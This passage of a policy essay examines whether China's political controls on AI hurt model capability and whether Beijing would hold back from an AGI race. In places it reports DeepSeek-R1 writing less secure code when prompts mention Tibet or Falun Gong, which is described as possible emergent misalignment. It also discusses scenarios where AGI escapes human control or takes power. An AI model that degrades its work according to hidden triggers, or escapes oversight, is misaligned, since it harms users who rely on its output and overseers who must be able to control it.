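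This is good evidence that political post-training reduced R1's performance on ordinary academic tasks very little. However, it comes from Perplexity, which made the altered version and had a commercial reason to show that its work had done no harm. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's download page, describes how the company used human reviewers and AI judges to grade political answers, but that isn't independent testing. Lin gives some outside support, reporting that other groups have also produced versions of R1 that answer sensitive questions and largely keep their benchmark scores.

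A more serious problem is that this kind of test measures only reversible losses. If DeepSeek left useful text out of pretraining, or used computing power for political post-training instead of something else, removing the restrictions would not undo the loss. The two versions would have almost the same scores, and both might be worse than an R1 developed without political constraints from the start.

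A better experiment would be to train two copies of the same unfinished model and give only one of them political post-training. A developer would have to run it, because outsiders rarely have both such a model and enough computing power. None of the researchers above ran this experiment. The evidence so far suggests that political post-training reduces the capability of models like R1 very little, but it doesn't rule out larger losses elsewhere.

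### Political words and faulty code

Political alignment can also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. The best example comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, a study in which the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs and checked them for serious security flaws. It found such flaws in 19% of the programs when the request contained no political words, and in 27.2% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

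According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the study combined 50 programming tasks with 121 combinations of added details and ran each version five times, making 30,250 tests. Each combination therefore produced 250 programs, so the Tibet result means about 20 more flawed programs than the researchers would otherwise have expected. With so many combinations, a few would produce high figures by chance, and the Tibet result may look more dramatic because CrowdStrike chose it as an example. But the researchers found that political details worsened the code more generally.

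R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, according to The Hacker News (2025). Its reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, but it then refused to write the code. According to Lin, R1 can also stop reasoning step by step when it reaches the sensitive part of a request that mixes political and ordinary questions.

Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike as suspecting "emergent misalignment", in which training on one narrow subject causes bad behaviour in another. Training R1 to react negatively to words such as "Falun Gong" may have made it write worse code when those words appeared. CrowdStrike does not believe that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage its critics' software. However, it could not see how DeepSeek trained the model, so its explanation is a guess.

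These failures matter to a Tibetan organisation that needs safe software, but they are weak evidence of where R1 stands relative to the frontier, because hardly any programming requests mention Tibet or Falun Gong. If one in 1,000 did, for example, and the rate of flaws in those programs rose from 19% to 27.2%, the overall rate would rise only to 19.008%. Without the added details, R1 was also fairly close to a Western open model, which produced flawed code in 16% of cases, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

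The three-point difference between R1 and the Western model could have many causes besides politics, most obviously general skill at programming. But the Tibet result confirms part of what Toner, Xiao and Ding argued in 2023, that developers cannot restrict a model precisely. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

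### The cost in data and staff time

The effect of censoring training data on a model's capability is harder to measure, because nobody can compare a finished model with the one its developer would have trained on uncensored text. GLM-Z1's detailed answers about Tiananmen suggest that at least some developers leave a great deal of politically sensitive text in their pretraining data. Ablove and colleagues argue that developers have little choice, because removing everything objectionable from so much data is effectively impossible.

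Baichuan may have lost useful knowledge along with political content when it stopped using questionable sources, but the CAC's account doesn't name the sources or describe what happened to the model.

China's older censorship also limits the data available for training, because platforms have been deleting text for decades. Pan and Xu point out that accounts of protests and other collective action are largely missing from Chinese-language training text. Developers can't recover posts that censors deleted before anyone copied them. These gaps probably harm a model's understanding of Chinese politics and society much more than its technical skills, since few deleted posts would have contained technical material.

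There is even less evidence on staff time. In *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, a ChinaTalk article from early 2024, Yu reports that DeepSeek had 20 people writing test cases for many kinds of unsafe answers. Twenty skilled people are a real expense for a young company, but only some of their work concerned politics. American developers also pay people to test for dangerous or offensive answers, so only the political work puts a Chinese company at a disadvantage.

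Filtering also wastes computing power. The answers that DeepSeek and Qwen blocked were, on average, almost as long as their normal ones, so the services had already used most of the computing power needed for a full answer before discarding it. But sensitive political questions are probably a small share of what people ask, so the overall waste is minor.

Political restrictions may also reduce Chinese companies' sales abroad. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* notes that they can make Chinese models less useful outside China. Companies such as Perplexity can reduce this problem by altering open-weight models, though the Chinese developer may earn nothing from the new version. A foreign university or newspaper that needs reliable answers about Taiwan might choose an American model instead. Lost customers mean less money for training, but none of these studies measured how many customers Chinese companies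 lose this way.

### Distance to the frontier as a rough check

Tests of individual models can miss losses in capability that are spread across the whole industry. If content controls caused large losses of this kind, Chinese models should eventually fall well behind American ones, so the gap is a rough check on the controls' total effect.

That distance has shrunk while the content controls have been in force. In 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding heard estimates that it was at least two or three years. In early 2024 Yu tested four Chinese models on only a small number of questions about politics, law and history, and found the best of them close behind ChatGPT on questions that did not trigger censorship. Pan and Xu write that DeepSeek-R1 matched the most advanced American models in January 2025. ABC Color reported that by 2026 Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max were close to the best American models.

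Kimi and Qwen are useful examples because researchers have found direct evidence of censorship in both model families. Filters on Kimi's chat service blocked nearly half of the questions Ablove and colleagues asked in March 2025, and small Qwen models received the highest possible steering scores in Frank's test. Neither result shows how K3 or Qwen3.8-Max answers political questions today. But Moonshot and Alibaba evidently controlled their products' political answers while building some of China's strongest models.

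Price is another rough indicator. Ablove and colleagues report that DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of output from R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1. Prices depend on profit margins and model efficiency as well as compliance. Still, a company with a crushing regulatory burden would have struggled to sell a rival product for less than a twentieth of the price.

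The remaining lag reflects more than censorship. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chinese developers have less money than the richest American companies. China also has advantages that may hide some of the damage. Its large online population produces enormous amounts of data, the state supports its AI industry, and a country that is behind can copy methods that the leader has already published. In months, the relationship is roughly:

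lag = delay from chips and money + delay from censorship − time gained from China's advantages

Suppose that the lag were six months. The same lag would fit very different costs of censorship.

| Delay from chips and money (illustrative) | Time gained from advantages | Delay from censorship |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 months | 0 months |
| 9 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 5 months | 2 months | 3 months |
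| 4 months | 7 months | 9 months |

In the last row, censorship sets Chinese models back by more than the whole lag, because China's advantages outweigh its shortage of chips and money. The lag is an upper limit on the setback from censorship only if the shortage does at least as much harm as the advantages do good. That seems likely, since a shortage of chips directly limits the size of the models a company can train and the number of experiments it can run. But it is an assumption, and nobody has measured the effect of either the shortage or the advantages well.

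The delays may also interact. A laboratory with plenty of computing power can easily run another round of post-training, while one with a severe shortage has to give up something else to do so. Political alignment could therefore set back a Chinese company more than the same training would set back an American one. The Perplexity result makes a large effect less likely for R1 but cannot rule one out, because removing the restrictions would not recover the computing power DeepSeek used to impose them.

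Roach's prediction of "small language models" has held up poorly. Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that political restrictions would spill over into harmless requests, but the damage has mostly been limited to areas close to politics, and it hasn't kept Chinese laboratories well behind the frontier. The best evidence so far suggests that the controls weaken models only a little in mathematics and programming, and more in history, journalism and the study of Chinese society. If the controls do so little harm to capability, Beijing's decision to keep them is weak evidence of whether it puts control first.

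## When Beijing has tightened and loosened control, 2017 to 2026

A better way to judge Beijing's priorities is to see whether its controls change when its circumstances do. If Beijing always ranked control above speed, it should treat AI companies about as strictly when China is behind as when it is ahead.

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan argue in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and the economy can bear the cost, and loosen it when they think China has fallen behind and needs growth.

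### Four periods since 2017

Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into what they call the Go-Go, Crackdown, Catch-Up and Crossroads eras.

| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Lead agency | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Ministry of Science and Technology | Loose: national AI plan, subsidies, few rules |
| Early 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Growth of 2.3% in 2020 and 8.4% in 2021 | CAC | Tight: rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, campaign against technology companies |
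| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 and 5.4% in 2023 | CAC and NDRC | Looser: softened Interim Measures, general AI law delayed |
| From early 2025 | Back at the frontier | Weak, with venture funding for AI start-ups down by almost half in early 2025 | Not yet clear | Not yet clear in mid-2025 |

The first period began with a national plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Cities and provinces used research parks and subsidies to compete for companies, and the state redirected its existing venture capital funds towards AI. The CAC played only a marginal role. Near the end of the period, party officials began to worry that convincing fake videos and news feeds run by algorithms could weaken their control over information, but they did little about it.

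By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and China published more AI research than any other country. Singer and Sheehan believe this persuaded many in the party that strict rules would not hold the industry back. The authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. They also wrecked the private tutoring industry. The CAC wrote its first two AI regulations in these years, but some of their requirements, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce.

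In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind. The restrictions did only modest harm at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. But nobody in Beijing could have known that in late 2022, when the chip controls looked like a threat to the whole industry.

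The economy was in trouble too. Growth in 2022 was the second lowest in at least 40 years, and property investment fell by 10%. In late 2022 people protested in the streets against Covid lockdowns. Youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the government then temporarily stopped publishing the figure. Singer and Sheehan conclude that the leadership was now willing to give up some control to catch up. Their main evidence is the softening of the Interim Measures, the growing influence of the NDRC and the delay to the general AI law.

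The dates fit this theory only loosely. The CAC published its strict draft in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, so the new circumstances had not yet changed its approach. It then made most of its concessions within weeks, although China's technological position had hardly changed. A delay inside the government could explain both facts, if the leaders changed course over the winter and the CAC caught up only after the Politburo's instruction in late April. But the theory would then predict the direction of policy better than its timing.

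### Why there was no clear forecast for 2025

DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leaders' confidence in January 2025, while the economy stayed weak. Singer and Sheehan write that technological confidence and economic growth had moved together since 2017 but were now moving in opposite directions. Renewed confidence pointed towards tighter control and the weak economy towards looser control, so the theory gave no clear prediction.

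They saw early signs of tightening. Officials in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were reportedly screening investors before they could meet the company's managers, and had told headhunters not to approach its staff. The CAC was also planning digital identity documents that would give the state more data about internet users and give companies less. But the government badly wanted AI to revive growth, and private investors were pulling back.

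The first period raises a problem for this reasoning. Singer and Sheehan themselves say that from 2017 to 2020 the economy was growing steadily and the leaders thought China was behind in AI. The two factors favored different policies then as well, and policy was loose.

Technological confidence alone fits all three completed periods. Policy was loose when leaders felt behind, tight when they felt they had caught up, and looser when they felt behind again. Growth alone doesn't fit, because it was healthy in both the loose first period and most of the tight second one. The authorities also stopped Ant's share sale in November 2020, a year when the economy grew by only 2.3%. A simpler theory based on confidence alone would therefore have predicted tighter control in 2025.

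### The measures of 2025 and 2026

Beijing has since introduced enough new policies to test that forecast. This table sorts the main ones by what they control.

| Measure | Date | What it mainly controls | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Plus programme | Plan announced August 2025 | Nothing directly; it promotes the use of AI | Towards growth |
| Labelling of AI content | In force September 2025 | Speech, and social harm from deception | Tighter |
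| Cybersecurity Law amendment | In force January 2026 | Security | Tighter |
| Order to unwind Meta's purchase of Manus | By May 2026 | Know-how | Tighter |
| Travel approval for AI staff | Reported May 2026, extended by September | Know-how | Tighter |
| Rules on human-like services | In force July 2026 | Social harm, with some control of speech | Tighter |
| Draft limits on AI exports | October 2026 | Know-how and security | Tighter, with wide exemptions |

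Six of the seven measures tightened something, so a simple count supports the forecast. But only two of the six have much to do with what AI models may say, and neither adds much political control. The labelling measures mostly extended the deep synthesis rules, which already required companies to mark misleading content. The rules on human-like services apply core socialist values to training data, but most of their provisions deal with user dependence and the protection of minors.

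Meanwhile, the CAC has been accepting model filings faster, and none of the newer measures brought back the retraining deadline it dropped in 2023. If confident leaders wanted stricter control of political speech, restoring the April 2023 draft would have been an obvious way to get it.

Singer and Sheehan suggest two reasons why the CAC might relax even as China grew stronger. It has become more confident that companies can control what their models say. It may also have decided that a chatbot is less dangerous than social media, because a forbidden answer about Taiwan reaches one person while a post can reach millions. Both are plausible, but the first works against their theory, because a stronger AI industry could lead to lighter procedures if technical progress makes censorship more reliable.

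AI Plus is also hard to fit into a period of tightening. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* describes a plan to bring AI into six important sectors of the economy, with the work about half finished within roughly a year. He sees it as an attempt to revive an economy suffering from a property crisis, an ageing population and falling consumer confidence. The theory would predict such a plan from a government worried about growth, so Beijing seems to have responded to economic weakness and technological strength at the same time, with different policies.

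The growth policy may lead to new controls. Singer argues that the faster China adopts AI, the sooner it will face problems such as unemployment among graduates and emotional dependence on AI companions. The plan calls for assessing the risks to employment. During the four-day university entrance exam in 2025, technology companies switched off some AI functions nationwide to prevent cheating. Regulators would have reason to deal with such problems whether or not they felt China was ahead.

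The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law is weak evidence that Beijing is either tightening or loosening control. It raised the maximum fines, but that doesn't show how often regulators will impose them, or whether they will do so for political content or for data leaks.

### Controls on AI staff and companies

Control has tightened most clearly over people and know-how. In 2025 the authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States but did not ban the trips, and some DeepSeek employees reportedly surrendered their passports. By May 2026 some leading figures at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but rarely by the staff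 of private firms. Officials were choosing whom to restrict based on each person's importance to the country, regardless of rank or employer.

The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reported that by September the travel approval requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September and apply, among others, to people suspected of endangering industrial and technological security. Both reports on travel approval come from Bloomberg and rely on unnamed sources. It isn't clear how many people need approval, but the two reports and earlier accounts from 2025 all describe tightening restrictions.

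Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. The Ministry of Commerce reviewed the deal, the NDRC led a further security review, and Beijing ordered Meta to unwind the purchase. The authorities also barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China during the investigation, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Straits Times. They also moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology firms.

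In 2026 the NDRC led the review that stopped one of the best-known foreign purchases of a Chinese AI company. This complicates the Carnegie account, which treats the agency's rise in 2023 as a sign that Beijing was giving growth more weight relative to control. An agency that promotes growth can evidently favour strict controls when they keep valuable technology in the country.

These restrictions may well slow Chinese AI. Engineers who want an international career may leave earlier, before anyone considers them important enough to restrict, and founders may find it harder to raise foreign money or sell their companies. But Beijing appears to be accepting some damage to its own industry in order to deny the United States an advantage, which a government that is racing could do. This is different from choosing control over speed, as Beijing would be doing if it required political training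 that made models worse.

### The draft limits on exporting AI technology

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 23 of the 40 are AI technologies, and of those, six would be banned from export and 17 would need a licence.

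Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists the proposed bans. They include AI that writes malicious code and disguises it from security software, agents built for defence or core government systems, and large models trained on China's "core data", a legal category for the most sensitive information. Licences would cover some chip designs, agent technologies and methods for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. They would also cover the core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests:

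- its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on certain measures.

The core technology includes the model's parameters, source code and architecture.

The size test would affect Chinese models sooner than the test on training calculations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the threshold, while four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had already passed 2 trillion parameters. Many Chinese models save computing power by activating only a small part of their parameters for each task, so the number of calculations understates how capable they are. A developer could avoid the size test by keeping a model just under the limit. The top-ten test is harder to avoid because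 it covers performance, usage, safety and training efficiency, and the draft doesn't specify which ranking it would use.

The 10²⁶ figure also appears in American rules, including a 2023 executive order and a California law on the safety of advanced AI. The Chinese draft uses it only to decide which exports need a licence. A company could train a model ten times that size in Beijing and sell access to it without asking the commerce ministry. The ministry nevertheless presents the draft as a way to ensure that AI "remains under human control", in the words of Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Export limits could keep dangerous software away from foreign criminals, but they do not stop a Chinese laboratory from losing control of its own AI.

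The controls have wide exemptions. They do not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, or access to a Chinese model over the internet, which is how most foreign customers would use one. According to the commerce ministry's question-and-answer sheet, companies that publish open-source AI, or build and run their own data centres abroad, could get automatic licences and export almost as soon as they file. Putting a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, though a company using its own overseas cloud could also qualify for an automatic licence.

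The controls would therefore mainly affect companies that give a foreign customer a large, unpublished model or sell the technology behind it. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) suggests that the draft could hamper development, because laboratories are training ever larger models and Alibaba plans some with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. That claim seems too strong if automatic licences work as the ministry describes. However, the licences would give officials a procedure that they could later make slower or stricter.

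Unlike the CAC in 2023, the commerce ministry made many of its concessions before it published the draft, after consulting research institutes, industry groups and major companies. Officials had been working on the text since the first half of the year, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). If confidence generally made Beijing heavy-handed, this draft would probably have been harsher.

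Public comments closed on 15 November, and the limits were apparently still a draft in early December. In a note posted on 1 December, the Korean law firm Yulchon said it expected the ministries to settle the final scope after the comment period. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted two days later, still calls the additions a proposal, though the firm may have written it before comments closed.

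One part has been in force since 16 October. Companies must register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or let a foreign owner take control of it, even if the deal was already under way. The rule on foreign owners would cover another sale like that of Manus. ChinaTalk found no precedent for temporary registration in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and believes that Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license. Registration has not stopped the leading laboratories so far. According to a social media account with links to state television and an obvious interest in reassuring the industry, within a week DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use overseas.

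### Confidence or a foreign buyer

Many commentators connect the draft with China's technological progress, as the Carnegie theory would predict. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Bloomberg that Beijing had chosen industries in which China has a growing edge. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* say that China once imported technology but now exports it too, and needs to stop its core technologies from leaking out. A commentary on the Hong Kong news site HK01 says China has gone from fearing foreign restrictions to having leverage of its own.

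Another possible explanation is that Beijing was responding to American companies' attempts to acquire Chinese technology. It had added AI technologies to the catalogue once before, in August 2020, when the Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. Those additions covered speech and text recognition and personalised recommendations, according to Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020). A trade expert quoted by state media advised ByteDance to consider halting its negotiations. The 2026 draft followed Meta's attempt to buy Manus.

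The two explanations overlap, since foreign companies rarely try to buy technology that is far behind their own. But a new American lead might end the controls if they depend on confidence. If they depend instead on the fear of losing technology, Beijing might keep them for as long as foreign companies wanted to buy it, even if China had fallen behind.

The US government has used similar controls. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, and later lifted the restriction. Restrictions on know-how are therefore poor evidence that China has a distinctive preference for control.

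### Weaknesses of the theory

Three completed periods are very few for testing an explanation. If policy in each had been loose or tight at random, with equal odds, a given explanation would match all three by luck one time in eight. An analyst who tried four unrelated explanations would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one that matched.

Singer and Sheehan also already knew what the policies had been when they divided the years into periods and described the leaders' mood in each. That mood is hard to measure independently. In 2017, for example, Chinese start-ups attracted 48% of the world's equity investment in AI, against 38% for American ones, which another analyst could have taken as grounds for confidence. Some policies also don't fit their periods well. Singer and Sheehan cite the deep synthesis rules as an example of the crackdown, but those rules took effect in January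 2023, after ChatGPT had supposedly changed Beijing's priorities.

A simpler explanation, which fits Sheehan's earlier research, is that new products prompt new rules, as ChatGPT did in 2023 and AI companions did in 2026. This accounts for the subjects and dates of the CAC's regulations at least as well as the cycle does, but it explains less about how strict they are. A new product can explain why the CAC wrote a rule in 2023, but not why the CAC then softened it.

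The theory better explains how strict the controls were and why Beijing launched a broader campaign against technology companies, which no new AI product can explain. But Xi Jinping also had other motives for that campaign. His drive against inequality targeted the companies' wealth, and the party was preparing for its hundredth anniversary in 2021.

The record since 2025 is the fairest test of Singer and Sheehan's theory, because they could not have fitted it to most of what happened. They had already seen the labelling rules and the first restrictions on DeepSeek's staff when they wrote. The later measures support a link between confidence and control over know-how, but much less so between confidence and control over political speech. The economic half of the theory is still largely untested, because these measures don't show whether a stronger economy would have led to more controls.

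### What the pattern would imply

If the theory is broadly right, whether Beijing puts control or speed first depends on how it sees China's position, and it is most willing to restrict its companies when it thinks they can withstand the restrictions. Strict measures introduced while Chinese laboratories are doing well would then be a poor guide to how Beijing would respond to an American breakthrough. In that case, the theory predicts that Beijing would loosen control, not keep holding its companies back regardless of what the United States does.

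The evidence for this comes mainly from 2023, when Beijing made concessions but gave up little political control. It has not yet had to choose between lowering the minimum political compliance it requires and falling far behind in AI.

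## Whether the controls would keep China from racing whatever the United States does

The Communist Party guards its power more closely than almost anything else, and this is a better reason than its censorship to expect China to hold back. A state that builds an AI nobody can control may lose power to it. On this view, Beijing would block such an AI at home to protect itself, even without an agreement with Washington.

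### Tegmark's argument from self-interest

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI safety, made this argument at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He expects companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people, before anyone knows how to control it. One reason is that most attempts to align language models have trained them not to say bad things, without changing their goals. Political alignment has the same limitation. Tegmark calls the competition between countries to build AGI a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes.

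Tegmark argues that governments should set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty, as they already do for medicines, aircraft and food. Each country would allow any AI tool that met its standards, but would stop companies from releasing AGI until they could provide quantitative evidence that it was safe, as regulators already require for jet engines and nuclear reactors. Because uncontrollable AGI could do so much damage, Tegmark would apply the standards to its development as well as its release. The United States and China might cooperate later, once each had its own rules and wanted other countries to adopt them.

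Tegmark's argument is much better than an inference from chatbots, because it gives Beijing a reason to limit what AI can do. But it doesn't depend on censorship, since he applies the same reasoning to the United States, which doesn't require AI to uphold core socialist values. China's content controls help his case only a little, by giving the state an agency experienced in testing models before launch and making companies change them.

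The argument also requires leaders to share Tegmark's view of the danger. He explains the lack of strict limits so far by saying neither government has fully understood what it stands to lose. That may be true, but it makes the forecast hard to test, because each further year of racing could mean leaders still haven't understood.

Tegmark, too, expects China's restraint to depend on what the United States does. He writes that a Western pursuit of dominance in AGI "virtually guarantees" that China will pursue it too, and that both sides will cut corners on safety. An invented example shows why the same government might hold back if the United States does but race if it doesn't. Suppose the party gives a score of 40 to an AGI that China builds and controls, −60 to one that the United States builds and controls, and −100 to one that nobody can control. If only one country races, there is a 30%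 chance that it loses control. If both race, they take less care and the chance rises to 50%, and each is equally likely to finish first.

| United States | China | Chance of losing control | Party's average score (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0% | 0 |
| Holds back | Races | 30% | −2 |
| Races | Holds back | 30% | −72 |
| Races | Races | 50% | −55 |

The party does slightly better by holding back if the Americans hold back, and much better by racing if they race. Holding back would not protect China from an American AI that escaped control. If losing control were certain, as Tegmark comes close to arguing, China would score −100 whenever the United States raced, and holding back would help only if it led the Americans to stop.

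### The case that China will race anyway

Tegmark was replying to a strategy that Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, calls the "entente". In the passage Tegmark quotes, Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear advantage by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and would share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy.

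Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected Beijing to make an extraordinary effort to compete once it grasped what AGI could do. Tegmark says that Amodei and Aschenbrenner both accept that such systems could take over, but predict that their side would keep control of them.

Amodei has since become more worried about the speed of AI development, and in September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow down. In the same essay he urged Washington to keep restricting chip sales, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", as The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said the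 United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China.

The main strength of this case is that any great power would find it very hard to leave AGI to a rival if AGI gave its owner a decisive military advantage. But that reasoning would apply equally to any large country with good laboratories, so it provides little evidence about China in particular. It is also much weaker if Tegmark is right that the winner couldn't control the AGI it had built.

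Amodei's plan doesn't assume that China will race whatever the United States does, either. He hopes that a large enough American lead would persuade adversaries to give up competing and accept a share of the benefits. He therefore expects China's behaviour to depend on how far ahead the United States gets, whereas Tegmark expects it to depend on whether the United States races.

### Musk's account of warning Chinese leaders

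Elon Musk has described Chinese leaders reasoning much as Tegmark hopes they will. Butts reports in *Elon Musk says China is ‘on team humanity’* that Musk spent three days in China at the end of May 2023 and met high-ranking officials. He warned them that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could take power from the Communist Party. In July he told two members of Congress that he thought the warning had "resonated", and that Beijing was acting on regulation because of this risk.

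The dates don't support him. The CAC published its draft in April and approved the Interim Measures on 23 May, both before he arrived. Officials had almost six weeks after the visit to add a safeguard against superintelligence before they signed the final text, but added none. The published text was softer than the draft and exempted research, where a superintelligence would first appear.

Musk may well have given the warning, and his hosts may have agreed with it. But he was guessing at its effect, and he had a business reason to describe Beijing's motives favorably, since Tesla has a factory in Shanghai, which he visited on the same trip. At most, the story shows that some senior Chinese officials had heard the argument by mid-2023.

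### Whether the controls reach frontier development

For the content controls to support the forecast, three conditions have to hold:

- the controls bind on frontier development;
- they stay in place when the United States pulls ahead;
- the party's concern about what AI says carries over to what AI can do.

The controls hardly constrain frontier development, because they exempt research and because political post-training seems to reduce models' general ability only a little. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society who worked in China for nearly two decades, says that China regulates AI more than the United States does, and even more than Europe, but that this "really hasn't slowed them down that much".

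Graylin means this to reassure Americans that they can adopt rules of their own without falling behind. But if China's rules have not slowed it much so far, they are unlikely to keep it out of a race.

Graylin believes that China would slow down if the United States did, and calls the opposite view one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries. His reasons have little to do with censorship. He says that the government mainly wants to spread good-enough AI through industry, and that only one or two Chinese laboratories may share the American ambition to build AGI. He also points out that China turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington agreed to sell them, though he estimates that they perform about twice as well as Huawei's. In his view, Beijing preferred to protect its own chipmakers even if that delayed its laboratories by one to three months.

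American officials have noticed the same reluctance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This reluctance is some of the best evidence that Beijing will give up speed for another goal, in this case self-sufficiency. But a government preparing for a long race might make the same choice, because Washington could stop selling chips at any time. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

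One or two laboratories are enough for a race, though, and Graylin himself describes how quickly another can appear. A large food delivery company recently released a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, trained on 50,000 Huawei chips, that ranked among the best open models in the world.

### Whether they would survive an American lead

ChatGPT is the only real precedent for an American breakthrough under the content controls. Beijing responded by loosening its draft rules, which doesn't suggest that it would accept much delay. Neither does its response to chip sanctions. Graylin says that the day after the sanctions began, officials called each of his friends in the semiconductor industry to offer money and help finding customers. The government then required data centres to buy some of their chips from Chinese suppliers. Graylin's evidence is anecdotal, but it fits Tegmark's expectation that China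 responds to American pressure by trying harder.

China's willingness to race could also depend on the size of the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A government in that position has more to gain from racing than one that is hopelessly behind. Amodei's strategy would try to make the American lead too large for China to close, but China might race hardest while the United States was still building that lead.

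Graylin also says that when DeepSeek released its model to the public, officials scolded its founder, Liang Wenfeng, for giving away something so good. After the world reacted well, according to Graylin, they decided that he should probably keep doing it. He doesn't explain how he knows this. If it is true, officials quickly gave up their caution about a powerful model because releasing it had made China look strong.

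The censorship could easily continue after an American breakthrough, because it burdens developers so little. Someone using a Chinese chatbot during an all-out race might notice no change in its political answers, so continued censorship would be poor evidence that China was holding back.

### Whether concern about speech becomes concern about capability

Even if the present rules don't restrain frontier laboratories, leaders who feared powerful AI could write new ones that did. The best sign of such a fear is Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS says this was the first time he is known to have mentioned loss of control (*shikong*) as a risk of AI in particular. He had given a similar warning at a Politburo study session in January, but about future technologies in general.

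Chinese policy has long called for AI to be "controllable". Arcesati explains that the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for Chinese technology. "Loss of control" is a less ambiguous term.

Specialists writing for DigiChina drew different conclusions from the speech. Arcesati doubts that it shows concern about alignment as AI safety researchers use the word. Xi distinguished between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which may mean he worries about flaws in how developers design models. But an essay published the day before in the party's top theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power.

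Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a subtle but meaningful change, because Xi gave AI risks a prominent place instead of a brief mention at the end. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China focuses more on the measures Xi called for, including new laws, systems to monitor technical risks and emergency procedures. She also notes that he remained committed to open-source AI despite the safety concerns.

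Lu's explanation for the change complicates the forecast. She writes that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, and have taken it more seriously as their companies approach the frontier. If an American breakthrough left Chinese companies behind again, Beijing might give safety less priority at the point when the forecast most depends on its concern.

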